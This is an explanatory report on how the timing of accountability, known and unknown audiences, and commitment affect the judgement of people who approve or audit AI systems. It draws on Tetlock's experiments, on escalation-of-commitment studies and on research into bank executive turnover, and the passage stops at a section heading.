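# Pre-decisional and post-decisional accountability for people who oversee AI

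## What it means to be accountable before or after a decision

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain and justify a judgement to another person or body, called the audience. Psychologists have run experiments on accountability since the 1970s, and a systematic review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, summarises 266 of them. People who expect to answer for a judgement sometimes weigh the evidence more carefully, but in other conditions they defend what they already think or shift towards the audience's opinion. The effect depends largely on when they learn they will have to explain themselves, whether they have taken a position by then, and what they know about the audience. These findings are relevant to people who check AI systems, because a company that asks someone to approve a system may later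 ask that person why they approved it.

### Five moments in one approval

Suppose a company asks a reviewer to approve an AI model for release. The task looks like a single act, but it contains five separate moments:

1. Notice: she learns that she will have to explain her verdict.
2. Evidence: she sees the test results and whatever else bears on the release.
3. Reasons: she writes down what speaks for and against it.
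4. Commitment: she states or records a position that others can hold her to.
5. Explanation: she gives her account to the audience.

A reviewer normally explains her decision last, but the order in which she learns she must explain it, sees the evidence and commits to a view can vary. She may have already approved the system when the company tells her that a safety committee wants to hear her reasons. The approval form may put the box for the verdict above the space for reasons, so that she commits to a verdict before she works through her reasons. Or she may have told a colleague that the system looks fine before opening the test results, which gives her a position to protect before she has any evidence.

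Pre-decisional accountability is accountability that a person learns of before seeing the evidence or forming a view. Post-decisional accountability is accountability for a position the person has already taken. Neither term refers to when the person explains the decision. According to the research, the reviewer should know early that the committee will ask for an explanation, and she should still be uncommitted while she thinks. She can give the explanation a week after the verdict. In a popular summary of this research, justifying a decision beforehand improves it and justifying it afterwards entrenches it. That wording is wrong because it refers to the timing of the explanation. Taken literally, it would have the reviewer argue her case to the committee before she had made up her mind.

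*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which every participant who expected to justify an opinion learned of this before taking a stand. Some wrote down their thoughts before committing themselves and others did so afterwards, but all of them wrote before the conversation in which they expected to justify their views. Those who wrote first, for a listener whose views they did not know, considered more sides of the question, while those who committed first mostly wrote in their own defence. Early notice therefore does not protect a person from defensive thinking after she has committed herself. A reviewer can be under pre-decisional accountability on Monday and post-decisional accountability on Tuesday simply because she has said "approve" in between.

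The experimenters promised participants that their written thoughts would stay confidential and that only their ratings of each policy would go to the person they expected to talk to. This limits what a company can copy from the set-up, because a reviewer's working notes may go straight to the committee. Others can then hold her to any written argument for release, so she may commit herself to a position as she writes down her reasons.

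### The social contingency model

The theory behind the experiment is the social contingency model, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed in 1985. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the original paper, Tetlock assumed that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed that they want to do so without much mental effort. What people do under accountability therefore depends on which defensible position takes the least effort to reach, which depends on whether they are already committed and whether they know the audience's views.

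People who are uncommitted and know what their audience thinks can most easily just agree. Tetlock called this the acceptability heuristic, in which people adopt the position that their audience will obviously accept and avoid the work of weighing alternatives. A reviewer who knows that the head of product considers the system ready may sincerely come to think so too. In an interview that Beck (2017) published as *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock remarked that people often move towards the social centre of gravity without being aware of it, though some return to their earlier view once the audience has gone. The 1989 results also suggest that agreement is not always just laziness. Participants shifted towards a known audience only if they had first had time to think and write, which led Tetlock and colleagues to suspect that they were working their way into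 the other person's point of view, which takes more effort than copying it.

If the person is uncommitted and does not know the audience's views, they cannot simply agree with the audience. The best preparation is then pre-emptive self-criticism, which means imagining a reasonable critic's objections and testing a view against them before adopting it. Anyone designing an approval process would want this response, but it can fail to occur even when the conditions for it are right. Tetlock and colleagues pointed out that people facing an unknown audience might simply move to the middle of the scale, where they cannot be very far from any listener's view. They might also guess at the audience's position and shift towards it, while still doing some honest self-criticism. In a release review, the midpoint is "approve with conditions", and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a reviewer chose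 it by thinking the decision through or by hedging.

Someone who publicly takes a position and then abandons it looks weak or careless, so after committing, people find it less appealing to agree with the audience or criticise themselves. They instead spend most of their thinking on reasons why their position was right, which is called defensive bolstering. In the 1989 experiment, this happened only when participants had both committed to a position and expected to answer to an audience. Participants who took a stand anonymously thought about the issues in as many-sided a way afterwards as those who had not yet taken one.

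A person who bolsters a decision may still be right, because the term describes only where their effort goes. Tetlock conceded a related point to Beck, that a researcher can identify each of the three responses with some precision in the laboratory, but outside it the same conduct can pass for rigidity or principle depending on who describes it. When a reviewer stands by her approval under questioning, her answers are poor evidence of whether she would approve the system again if she came to it fresh, but they do not show that the approval was wrong.

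*Accountable for What?*, a later study of how accountability affects civil servants, presents bolstering as what happens when people are asked to justify a decision only after making it. The study does not investigate bolstering, because civil servants should always expect to answer for their work. The same could be said of people who approve AI systems. But a standing duty to answer only gives people notice and does not stop them from committing to a position. The participants in the 1989 study bolstered even though they had known from the start that they would have to justify themselves. Reviewers may therefore still bolster if their organisation tells them once, on their first day, that they are accountable for everything.

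### Which audiences produce self-critical thought

Tetlock is not an enthusiast for accountability in general. Most forms of it, he told Beck, "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". The useful form is a narrow one, and the standard description of it comes from a review of the literature by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that self-critical thought is most likely when people learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience with these characteristics:

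- its views are unknown to them;
- it cares about accuracy;
- it cares about how they reached the judgement more than about which answer they gave;
- it is reasonably well informed;
- it has a legitimate reason to ask.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularised a shorter version, in which people need early notice, an audience with unknown views, and a belief that the audience is well informed and wants the truth. That version omits legitimacy, which should be included. According to the 1999 review, as Beck quotes it, people who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more forcefully or stop engaging with the task. A reviewer who regards the safety committee as a public-relations exercise might do either. The wording of the request may also matter. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) observe in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that a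 word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or an expression of curiosity into a cross-examination, but they add that researchers have not yet fully investigated these effects.

Researchers repeatedly distinguish process accountability, in which the audience judges how a person reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which it judges how the decision turned out. Experimental results have tended to favour process accountability, and most organisations use a mixture of the two.

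Keeping the audience's views unknown is the hardest of these conditions to arrange at work, because everyone in a company knows that it would like to release its product. Written rules create a similar but less obvious problem. Patil and colleagues note that the laboratory studies mostly did not tell participants which procedures their evaluators approved of, whereas organisations tend to publish theirs. A person who knows exactly what a satisfactory file looks like can produce one. The acceptability heuristic then applies to the paperwork, and people follow the recognised procedure, including its defects.

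The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The study of civil servants equated detailed rules with an audience whose views are known, and predicted that people would put less effort into decisions under such rules. Its two experiments, an online scenario and a classroom experiment, gave that prediction only tentative support. Knowing the standard is also different from knowing which verdict the audience hopes for. Participants in the 1989 experiment who faced an unknown audience lacked the second kind of knowledge, because nobody had told them whether their listener was liberal or conservative. A safety committee could in principle publish its criteria without revealing which way it leans on a particular system.

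It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI oversight, because the evidence comes overwhelmingly from people doing other tasks. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites an earlier review which found that about 83 per cent of the experimental work took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used student samples. The same study is among the closer matches to the AI case, because its participants were professionals and their task resembled an approval. They read 18 pieces of conflicting evidence about the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation and judged how likely it was that the chief executive had mismanaged it.

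In one sample of 85 judges and other legal professionals, those who expected to explain themselves face to face remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it. Accountability therefore made them more careful with facts, which is useful. But they did not weigh the two sides against each other any more than the others did, although the theory suggests that accountability can encourage this more integrated reasoning.

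Two earlier samples in the study, one of students and one of regulators, showed no effect of accountability. The notice had appeared among the other information about the case, and conversations afterwards revealed that some participants had missed or disregarded it. For the third sample, the researcher made the notice simpler and stronger. Early notice can only work if the person takes it in, and a sentence in a long policy document may not be enough.

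### Three oversight roles, and who decides

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) breaks accountability down into the questions of who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences. With AI systems, even the "who" needs to be defined carefully, because at least three jobs with different powers are called oversight.

Red-teamers try to make a system fail or cause harm to find its flaws before others do. They report their findings, usually with a judgement of how serious each one is, but they do not ordinarily decide whether the company releases the system.

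An auditor checks a system, or a company's practices and claims, against a standard and gives an opinion on whether they meet it. Auditors decide what opinion to give, but the company, a customer or a regulator normally decides whether to act on it.

A deployment reviewer decides whether a company releases an AI system, or advises those who decide. Some people with this title can stop a release, while others write a recommendation that an executive can overrule. Either kind may have to give a sign-off, which is a recorded statement by a named person that a system may move to the next stage or be released to users.

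People in all three roles may work from automated test results or from summaries written by another AI system. This exposes them to automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias differs from bolstering, but a person can be prone to both. She may accept a machine's all-clear without checking it, then defend it as her own conclusion after she has signed.

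Formal power matters more for who should take the blame than for how people respond to accountability. Tetlock and Mellers wrote about intelligence analysts, who advise governments but don't make the decisions, and still worried that analysts who depend on policymakers' approval would tell them what they wanted to hear. Tetlock's model applies to anyone who takes a position and has an audience. A red-teamer who enters a flaw as "minor" in a shared tracker has committed herself, perhaps weeks before somebody else decides on the release. If a deployment reviewer then asks her whether the flaw might be worse, the model predicts that she will spend most of her effort explaining why "minor" was right.

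## Experiments on when people are told they must explain themselves

The case for giving people early notice rests largely on three experiments that Tetlock ran, alone or with colleagues, in the 1980s. In a murder-trial experiment (1983) and a personality-prediction experiment (1987), participants learned at different times that they would have to explain themselves. The 1989 experiment on political opinions, described earlier, instead varied whether participants wrote down their thoughts before or after taking a position. It is therefore about commitment rather than notice, and an organisation could easily handle one of these well and the other badly.

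### Notice before or after the evidence

Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* reports an experiment in which 72 students acted as jurors and judged a murder suspect called Mr Grey. Some read the evidence against Grey first, and others started with the evidence in his favour. They then had two minutes to think about the evidence before recalling it. Some students never expected to justify their verdict, some learned before reading that they would have to, and some learned this only after they had read everything.

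Although everyone read the same facts, the order affected the verdicts of students who did not expect to justify themselves. They gave more weight to what they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. The effect was smaller among students who were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdicts. Tetlock and colleagues later attributed this to a greater willingness to attend to all the evidence and to revise a first impression when later facts contradicted it. According to Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's 1985 article, the reduction appeared only when people knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify themselves.

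Early notice seems to have changed how students read, not just how cautiously they chose a final answer. Students told late had not yet given a verdict, so if accountability only made people more cautious in choosing one, late notice should have worked as well as early notice, but it failed. A student who has decided by the third page that Grey did it will read the remaining pages with that in mind, and she does not reread them when she is told afterwards that she must explain her verdict.

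Tetlock also counted how many facts from the case each student recalled correctly. This is a rough check on the explanation, since people who read more attentively should remember more. The public-governance researcher Thomas Schillemans modelled the 2022 study *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* on the murder-trial experiment, and describes the study's results as in line with Tetlock's.

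The experiment could not show whether early notice made verdicts more accurate, because the case had no correct verdict. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task with known answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items from a personality questionnaire and then predicted how the same people had answered another 16. As in the murder trial experiment, some participants responded anonymously, some learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their responses, and some learned this only after seeing them.

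Participants with early notice gave more many-sided descriptions of the test-takers than both of the other groups and predicted their answers more accurately. Their confidence was also closer to their real success rate. (Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred predictions should get about 80 right, and people commonly get fewer.) More complex thinking statistically accounted for both the greater accuracy and the better-matched confidence. Late notice did not bring these benefits, but that does not mean it did harm.

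Tetlock and colleagues pointed to evidence that early notice does more than tell people that the task matters. Telling people that a judgement is important can make them more overconfident, whereas accountability made them less overconfident. If that holds for people who oversee AI, telling reviewers how much depends on a release will not have the same effect as telling them that they will have to explain their verdict.

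Other experiments only partly support the gain in accuracy. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions, which are forecasts about patients based on information in their case files. Accountability improved how well their confidence matched their performance, but only under some conditions, and it was unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy was related to how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. The experiment is fairly similar to the previous one, because participants in both used limited information about strangers to predict something else about them.

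In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) did find that students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately. The 247 undergraduates watched videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates, in two sessions over two weeks. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by choosing how many scenes showed good work and how many showed bad work, so they could measure the error in each rating. The experiment tested the effect of having to justify ratings but, unlike the personality experiment, did not test when people should learn of that requirement.

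The results may be mixed because extra thought helps only when the evidence contains something that a hasty reader would miss. Careful attention should help someone who is counting good and bad performances over two weeks of video. It may help a clinician much less with a forecast if the file contains little predictive information. Some AI evaluations may resemble the video task and others the clinical one. A reviewer who reads carefully may notice that a model failed in one language and passed in the others, but careful reading won't help her if nobody ran the test she needs.

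In both the murder-trial and the personality experiments, "late" meant after seeing the evidence but before giving an answer. The equivalent in a release review would be a reviewer who hears about the safety committee after reading the test results but before filling in the approval form. Neither experiment asked people to defend an answer they had already given. The experiment on political opinions examined what happens once people have taken a position.

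### Writing before or after taking a position

Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked them about four controversial policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on new nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Half of the groups wrote down their thoughts on each policy before rating it on seven-point scales, such as from foolish to wise, and the other half did so afterwards.

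Within each half there were four audience conditions. One group had no audience. Its members identified themselves only by a five-digit number of their own choosing, and the experimenter promised that researchers at another institution would analyse what they wrote. The other three groups expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about this person's views, one knew that the person was consistently liberal, and one knew that the person was consistently conservative. Participants in these three groups also signed their names. The experimenter said this would help match them with their partners, but the real purpose was to make them feel more personally answerable for their opinions.

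Two trained scorers then rated the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which combines differentiation (how many distinct considerations a writer recognises) and integration (how far the writer connects them). The ratings measure only the structure of the reasoning, so a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can get the same rating. The table below paraphrases three of the participants' answers and adds a similarly structured, invented note about an AI release.

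| Score | Structure | On capital punishment | On releasing a model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One consideration, no qualification | Killing is barbaric however bad the crime, and it is hard to see why anyone disagrees. | The model refused every dangerous request in testing, so it is safe. |
| 3 | Two or more considerations, left unconnected | Some crimes call for death, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. | The model refused every dangerous request, but the tests were all in English. |
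| 5 | Considerations weighed against each other | Victims and offenders see the matter differently; death is acceptable only for vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. | English-only tests are enough for a trial among English-speaking staff; a worldwide release needs tests in other languages. |

Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for writing that falls between these levels. A 7 requires awareness of complicated trade-offs between values or ways of looking at the world, and nobody in the experiment reached it. The scorers mostly agreed (their marks correlated at 0.87). Only one of them knew neither the hypotheses nor which condition a passage came from, and the researchers used that person's mark to settle disagreements.

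These were the average scores:

| Audience | Thoughts written first | Attitude stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who wrote before taking a position and did not know what their listener thought scored highest, with an average of 2.05. This was 0.49 points higher than people who also wrote first but had no listener, a small difference on a seven-point scale. Even in the highest-scoring group, the writing typically fell between seeing one side and clearly recognising two, so no condition produced deep deliberation. But the gap was large relative to the variation among participants, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistic. Each group had only about 40 people, so any estimate of the gap's size is rough.

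Participants who had already committed themselves by giving a rating showed the opposite effect. Expecting to talk to an unknown listener lowered their complexity score from 1.64 to 1.39, whereas it had raised the score by half a point in people who had not yet given a rating. Expecting a liberal listener lowered it to 1.32. The drop to 1.47 for a conservative listener only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

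The accountable participants in both columns of scores had early notice, so the left-hand and right-hand columns do not compare early notice with late notice. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when an organisation unexpectedly demands reasons from someone after the event.

The top row shows no sign that commitment simplified people's thinking when they had no audience, contrary to one of the researchers' predictions. They had expected some simplification because people like to feel that their opinions are consistent. But people who stated an attitude anonymously before writing down their thoughts scored 1.64, and those who wrote first scored 1.56, a difference well within chance. Tetlock and colleagues left open why commitment narrowed thinking only in people who expected a conversation. These people may mainly have been preparing to look good in it, or the prospect of meeting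 someone may have made them more aware of inconsistencies in their own views.

This may reassure reviewers who cannot help forming an early opinion, since this evidence suggests that a private hunch does not do the damage that a stated verdict does. However, answers in the experiment were unusually private, because nobody could trace them to the people who gave them. A draft verdict in a shared document, with the reviewer's name on it, is much less private.

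Another limit of the 1989 experiment is that it measured the complexity of participants' thinking, not its accuracy. Opinions on capital punishment or tuition charges can't be checked against correct answers, so nobody can say whether participants who scored 2 had better opinions than those who scored 1. Complex thinking went along with accurate prediction in the personality experiment, but a person can also weigh many considerations and give too much weight to a bad one. In an experiment on the dilution effect, accountability made people more easily distracted by irrelevant evidence. A company could infer from a high score on one of the invented release notes above that the reviewer had considered several things, but not that the model was safe.

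A simpler measure in the same experiment only partly matched the complexity scores. Judges sorted each thought as liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers calculated the share of each person's thoughts that fell on the side the person favoured. Among people who wrote their thoughts before stating their attitude, the share was 0.82 with no audience and 0.75 with an unknown one, as the complexity scores would suggest. But it was also 0.74 with a conservative audience, so people's thoughts were about as balanced when they knew the audience's views as when they didn't. Among people who stated their attitude first, accountability significantly increased one-sidedness only when the listener was liberal, with the share rising from 0.86 to 0.92.

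The participants' own politics probably explain part of this. They were mostly liberal and wrote down 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Conservative thoughts often appeared as qualifications to a liberal argument, which raise the complexity score. A listener who brought conservative arguments to mind could therefore make a liberal student's writing look more balanced. In an AI company, where most staff may expect a launch to go ahead, an audience known to be sceptical might have a similar effect, although no one has tested this. The students also moved their stated opinions towards the conservative listener, from an average of 4.80 to 4.37 on a scale where higher numbers were more liberal. With a liberal listener they moved to 5.49. An audience with known leanings may thus make people's reasoning somewhat more balanced, but also lead them to agree with it when it has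 given them no reason to.

The data also provide little evidence that people who face an unknown audience simply retreat to the middle of the scale. Their average attitude was 4.68, compared with 4.80 for people with no audience, and the midpoint was 4. An average can hide people moving inwards from both ends, but this group leaned liberal, so a general retreat to the middle should have shifted the average more than this.

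Personality made less difference than the researchers expected. People who scored high on dogmatism wrote less complex thoughts overall, but accountability affected them no differently from the others. Socially anxious participants thought in more complex ways when they were uncommitted and expected a listener whose views they didn't know, and in simpler ways when they had committed themselves and expected a conservative listener. Most of the other predictions about personality failed, so these two correlations, each from about 40 people, could easily be flukes and are not a good basis for choosing reviewers.

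### Students, regulators and judges

Most participants in this research have been students, who may be more willing than other people to do what an experimenter seems to want. Schillemans's 2022 study is useful because it moved the murder-trial experiment into a professional setting. Its participants were 86 students, 77 regulatory professionals, and 85 judges and other legal professionals, who all took part during courses or training sessions in the Netherlands.

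In the bankruptcy case described earlier, participants judged the chief executive instead of Mr Grey. Half of the evidence suggested mismanagement and half suggested the opposite. Participants had limited time to read it and could neither take notes nor go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement on a slider from 0 to 100 and justified their answer from memory. The order of the evidence varied, as in the murder trial.

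Among the students and regulators, the order of the evidence affected the verdict in the opposite direction from Tetlock's experiment. People who read the incriminating evidence last judged the executive more harshly, which psychologists call a recency effect. This is probably because Tetlock's jurors had two minutes to think before they recalled the evidence, while the classroom schedule left no time for this pause, so the last items were still fresh when participants gave their answer. The regulators were at least as prone to the effect as the students, and if anything slightly more so. A reviewer who reads the favourable test results last and signs straight away might make the same error, however experienced she is.

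Experience did help with recalling the evidence. The students made about twice as many mistakes as the regulators, and almost half of the regulators made none, compared with 8 per cent of the students. Schillemans notes that the regulators may have done better because the task was more familiar to them, and suggests repeating the comparison with a task that students know better.

Only the judges and legal professionals, who were told more plainly that they would have to explain themselves, responded to accountability. Their audience was peers and professors at the workshop. Accountability significantly improved their recall (p = 0.008) and reduced their errors (p = 0.027). The paper also reports, in less detail, that accountability lengthened decision times and removed the recency effect.

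Schillemans also tested whether the legal professionals reasoned better, by checking whether they listed their points as separate bullets or connected them in an argument. He found no improvement. His measure is much cruder than the seven-point complexity scale, and a person can think in an integrated way but write in bullets because it is quicker. Still, it is the study's closest measure to the outcome that mattered most in the 1989 experiment. For an approval process, the result suggests that early notice may get reviewers to read the file properly, but something else may be needed to get them to weigh what it contains.

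The successful round differed from the earlier ones in several ways: the participants had a different profession, the audience sat in the same room, and the notice was clearer. It is unclear which of these made accountability work. More important for this report, Schillemans compared early notice with no notice and did not include late notice. The study therefore supports the claim that accountability can make professionals more careful, but it adds nothing to the evidence from 1987 about timing.

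In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability affected them quite differently from participants in earlier laboratory studies. People in a real trade bring habits and assumptions about what a good decision looks like, and an AI company's staff would too.

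### What 266 experiments add

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. According to its supplement, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched five databases for the words "accountability" and "experiment" and added records from earlier reviews. After removing duplicates, they had 6,559 records. They read 594 of these in full and rejected most because they did not fit the review's definitions of accountability or of an experiment.

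The review reports many desirable effects of accountability on how people decide and behave. According to Schillemans, experiments have most often found that accountable people take longer to decide. This fits the idea that accountability makes people try harder, but taking longer is weak evidence of a better decision, since people can also spend the time preparing a defence.

The way the reviewers summarised the results limits what one can conclude from them. They scored each test of an effect as 1 if the effect was positive, 0 if there was none and -1 if it was negative, then averaged the scores. If two experiments out of three found a benefit and the other found nothing, the average is 0.67. This shows how consistent the findings are, but it ignores the size of the experiments and of the effects. The supplement also includes a diagram of how the timing of accountability affects various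 outcomes, but the reviewers left out the outcomes on which they had found no effect, to make it easier to read. A reader who used the diagram as evidence for early notice would therefore miss the null results.

Who took part in the studies matters at least as much. Most were laboratory studies of students, and the review found consistently larger effects in students than in professionals. An effect of 0.9 standard deviations among undergraduates therefore probably overstates the effect on people who approve products for a living. The reviewers warn that findings from behavioural research do not always carry over to public administration. The same caution applies to AI oversight, which is even less like laboratory tasks such as asking students for their opinion of the nuclear freeze.

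As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct replication of the murder-trial experiment, the personality experiment or the 1989 experiment. A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants. The 2022 study changed the case, the participants and the timing of the judgement, so it is better described as an adaptation. Other researchers have obtained related results with other tasks. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountability led people to take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously, judge more accurately how things vary together, and give better-calibrated probabilities, as well as experiments in which it made people cling to a losing course of action. These results support the general view that accountability changes how people think and that its effects depend on the conditions, but they are no substitute for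 repeating the comparison between early and late notice.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce too. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (July 2026) reports that nobody had yet run a field experiment on whether accountability reduces discrimination at work, even though people commonly recommend it for that purpose. Its analyses follow a preregistered plan, unlike those of the 1980s experiments. But it examines racial gaps in evaluations, not the effect of when people are told they must explain themselves.

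It would not be especially hard to test how the timing affects people who oversee AI. A company or a university could give reviewers the same file of mixed test results in different orders, and tell some of them before reading and others after reading that a committee will ask for their reasons. Half of each group would record a verdict before writing those reasons down. If the researchers planted known flaws in the system, they could also check whether the reviewers were right, which researchers could not do in the murder-trial and political-opinion experiments.

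## Answering for a decision that has already gone wrong

Nobody in the 1980s experiments had to defend a decision after learning that it had gone wrong, but a reviewer who has approved a system may have to defend that decision after the system starts to fail. Organisational researchers have studied this situation since the 1970s as escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action after bad news about it. Pala, Vriens and Vennix explain in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that a person in this situation has already suffered losses, can persist or withdraw, and does not know how either choice would turn out. Persisting is therefore sometimes right, so an experiment that shows people are reluctant to stop does not necessarily show that they should have stopped.

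In the first well-known experiment on such decisions, published in 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for choosing it. Responsibility is not the same as accountability, because a person can feel responsible for a mistake without ever having to answer for it. A later experiment added an audience to whom participants had to answer.

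### An insecure job and a sceptical board

In 1979, Frederick Fox and Staw had business students play administrators in a simulation and decide how much to allocate to a policy that was going badly. They varied how secure the administrator's job was and how much resistance the policy faced. According to Tetlock and colleagues, participants committed the most to the policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. Accountable participants also found it harder to write off money they had already spent and to admit a mistake, and they defended the policy in simplistic and self-serving ways.

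The sceptical board made people persist, even though withdrawing would have pleased it, because an administrator who had already backed the policy could agree with the board only by confirming its doubts about him. People who have not yet committed themselves do tend to move towards the views of an audience whose views they know. A safety committee that is openly suspicious of a reviewer could also make her persist with a decision she has already made.

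The experiment supports the claim that having to answer for a decision afterwards can make people more committed to it, but its conditions were rather harsh. Job insecurity and a hostile board both make it riskier to admit an error, so the result may come as much from fear of punishment as from the duty to explain. The experiment does not show that a friendly colleague who asks "why did you choose this?" would have any such effect.

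### Judging the process instead of the outcome

If people stick with a failing decision because they fear looking incompetent, changing what their audience judges might make it easier for them to stop. Itamar Simonson and Staw tested this and several other remedies in 1992. Participants made an investment, received bad news about it and then decided how much more to invest. The table follows the summary by Pala and colleagues.

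| Technique | What participants did or learned | Further investment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | They named results below which they would change policy | Lower |
| Threat reduction | The experimenters eased their worries about justifying themselves | Lower |
| Process accountability | Evaluators would judge how they made the decision | Lower |
| Outcome accountability | Evaluators would judge how well their first investment worked | Higher |
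| Thorough deliberation | They listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No reduction reported |
| Self-diagnosticity | They learned that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No reduction reported |

An appealing explanation for the two accountability results is that someone judged by how her first investment turned out can be vindicated only if it recovers, so she keeps putting money into it, while someone judged by how she decides can stop and still have done good work. Tetlock and Mellers cited the experiment in 2011 when describing a common objection to judging intelligence analysts by outcomes, which is that analysts who cannot retreat from a bad forecast may insist it was right and only the timing was off.

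The result has failed to replicate. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, published by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found none in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger accountability manipulation. A company may have other reasons to judge reviewers on process, but it should not expect this alone to make them willing to reverse an approval.

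Replications of Staw's 1976 experiment have done only slightly better. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two, one with mixed results and one that failed. The failed one, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found that its 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the original. The need to justify oneself is also only one possible cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of the causes by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), covered more than 35 years of research and a variety of competing explanations.

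The word "escalation" can also overstate what people do. Pala and colleagues asked business students to imagine being board members of a supermarket chain who strongly supported a discounting strategy. The students wrote a paragraph in its favour and decided how much of a million euros to invest in it. They then learned that it was performing poorly and decided again. Those who received no further help cut their average investment by about a fifth, from about €774,000 to €624,000. Students who received a list of factors that the company should monitor invested an average of €489,000 the second time, and those who saw a diagram of how such factors affect each other invested €433,000. Only the diagram lowered the sum significantly compared with no help, and the difference between the two aids could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not vary accountability, but it suggests that people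 who have argued for a course of action will retreat from it if they have something concrete to examine.

According to Pala and colleagues, however, William Boulding and others found in experiments in 1997 that better information did not make managers more willing to give up on failing new products, because the managers distorted it to justify their commitment. The two procedures that worked best were a stopping rule fixed beforehand and decoupling, in which a different person decides whether to continue. Pala and colleagues object that a fixed stopping rule discourages people from working out what is going wrong. Decoupling doesn't have this drawback, and field researchers have studied something close to it in banks.

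### Bad loans under new executives

When a borrower gets into difficulty, a bank can set money aside for the expected loss (a provision). It can later write the loan off and stop counting it as an asset. Both steps involve judgement, and both may embarrass the executives who approved the loan.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. They expected banks to recognise bad loans more readily after senior managers changed, and turnover did predict both provisions and write-offs. An executive who writes off a loan they made concedes a mistake, while a successor can attribute the mistake to somebody else and may even gain credit for spotting it.

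Bad loans may instead cause executives to lose their jobs. Staw and colleagues found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which weakens this explanation. But a board may learn of trouble before it appears in the accounts, replace the executive and tell the newcomer to deal with the bad loans. The trouble would then cause both the turnover and the write-offs, and the newcomer's lack of commitment to the loans might explain little of the link between them.

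Retirements at Indian government-owned banks avoid this problem, because chief executives there have to leave at a fixed age however the bank is doing. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, compared banks that went through 79 such changes of chief executive with similar banks that kept theirs in the same quarter. New chief executives increased provisions, measured relative to income, by 8.5 per cent in their first quarter. A change of chief executive therefore seems to raise provisions even when the bank's performance did not cause the change.

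It is less clear that newcomers see the loans more accurately. Sarkar and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Newcomers reveal losses that their predecessors hid.
- Newcomers exaggerate losses at the start, when they can blame a predecessor, so that later profits look better. Accountants call this a "big bath".
- Newcomers protect themselves against risks that they have not yet had time to understand.

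The additional provisions mostly reflected loans that later went bad, which counts against the big-bath explanation. But the banks also lent 7 per cent less in the year of the change. Their share prices fell by 1.7 per cent around the newcomer's first results, although earlier studies had found that investors tend to welcome honest disclosure of losses. The researchers concluded that self-protection fitted the evidence best. Newcomers thus had some reason to be cautious about old loans, but they may have been too cautious about new ones.

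Newcomers do not always begin by reporting bad news. In *Top executive turnover and loan loss provisions*, Enomoto and Fukaya (2023) studied Japanese regional banks from 2001 to 2020. Executives who came from outside or replaced someone the bank had forced out tended to set aside less for loan losses in their second year, which raised reported profits. A new executive has no past decision to defend but still has a reputation to build, and that can push reported profits up or down depending on the circumstances.

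### What happens when people expect a successor

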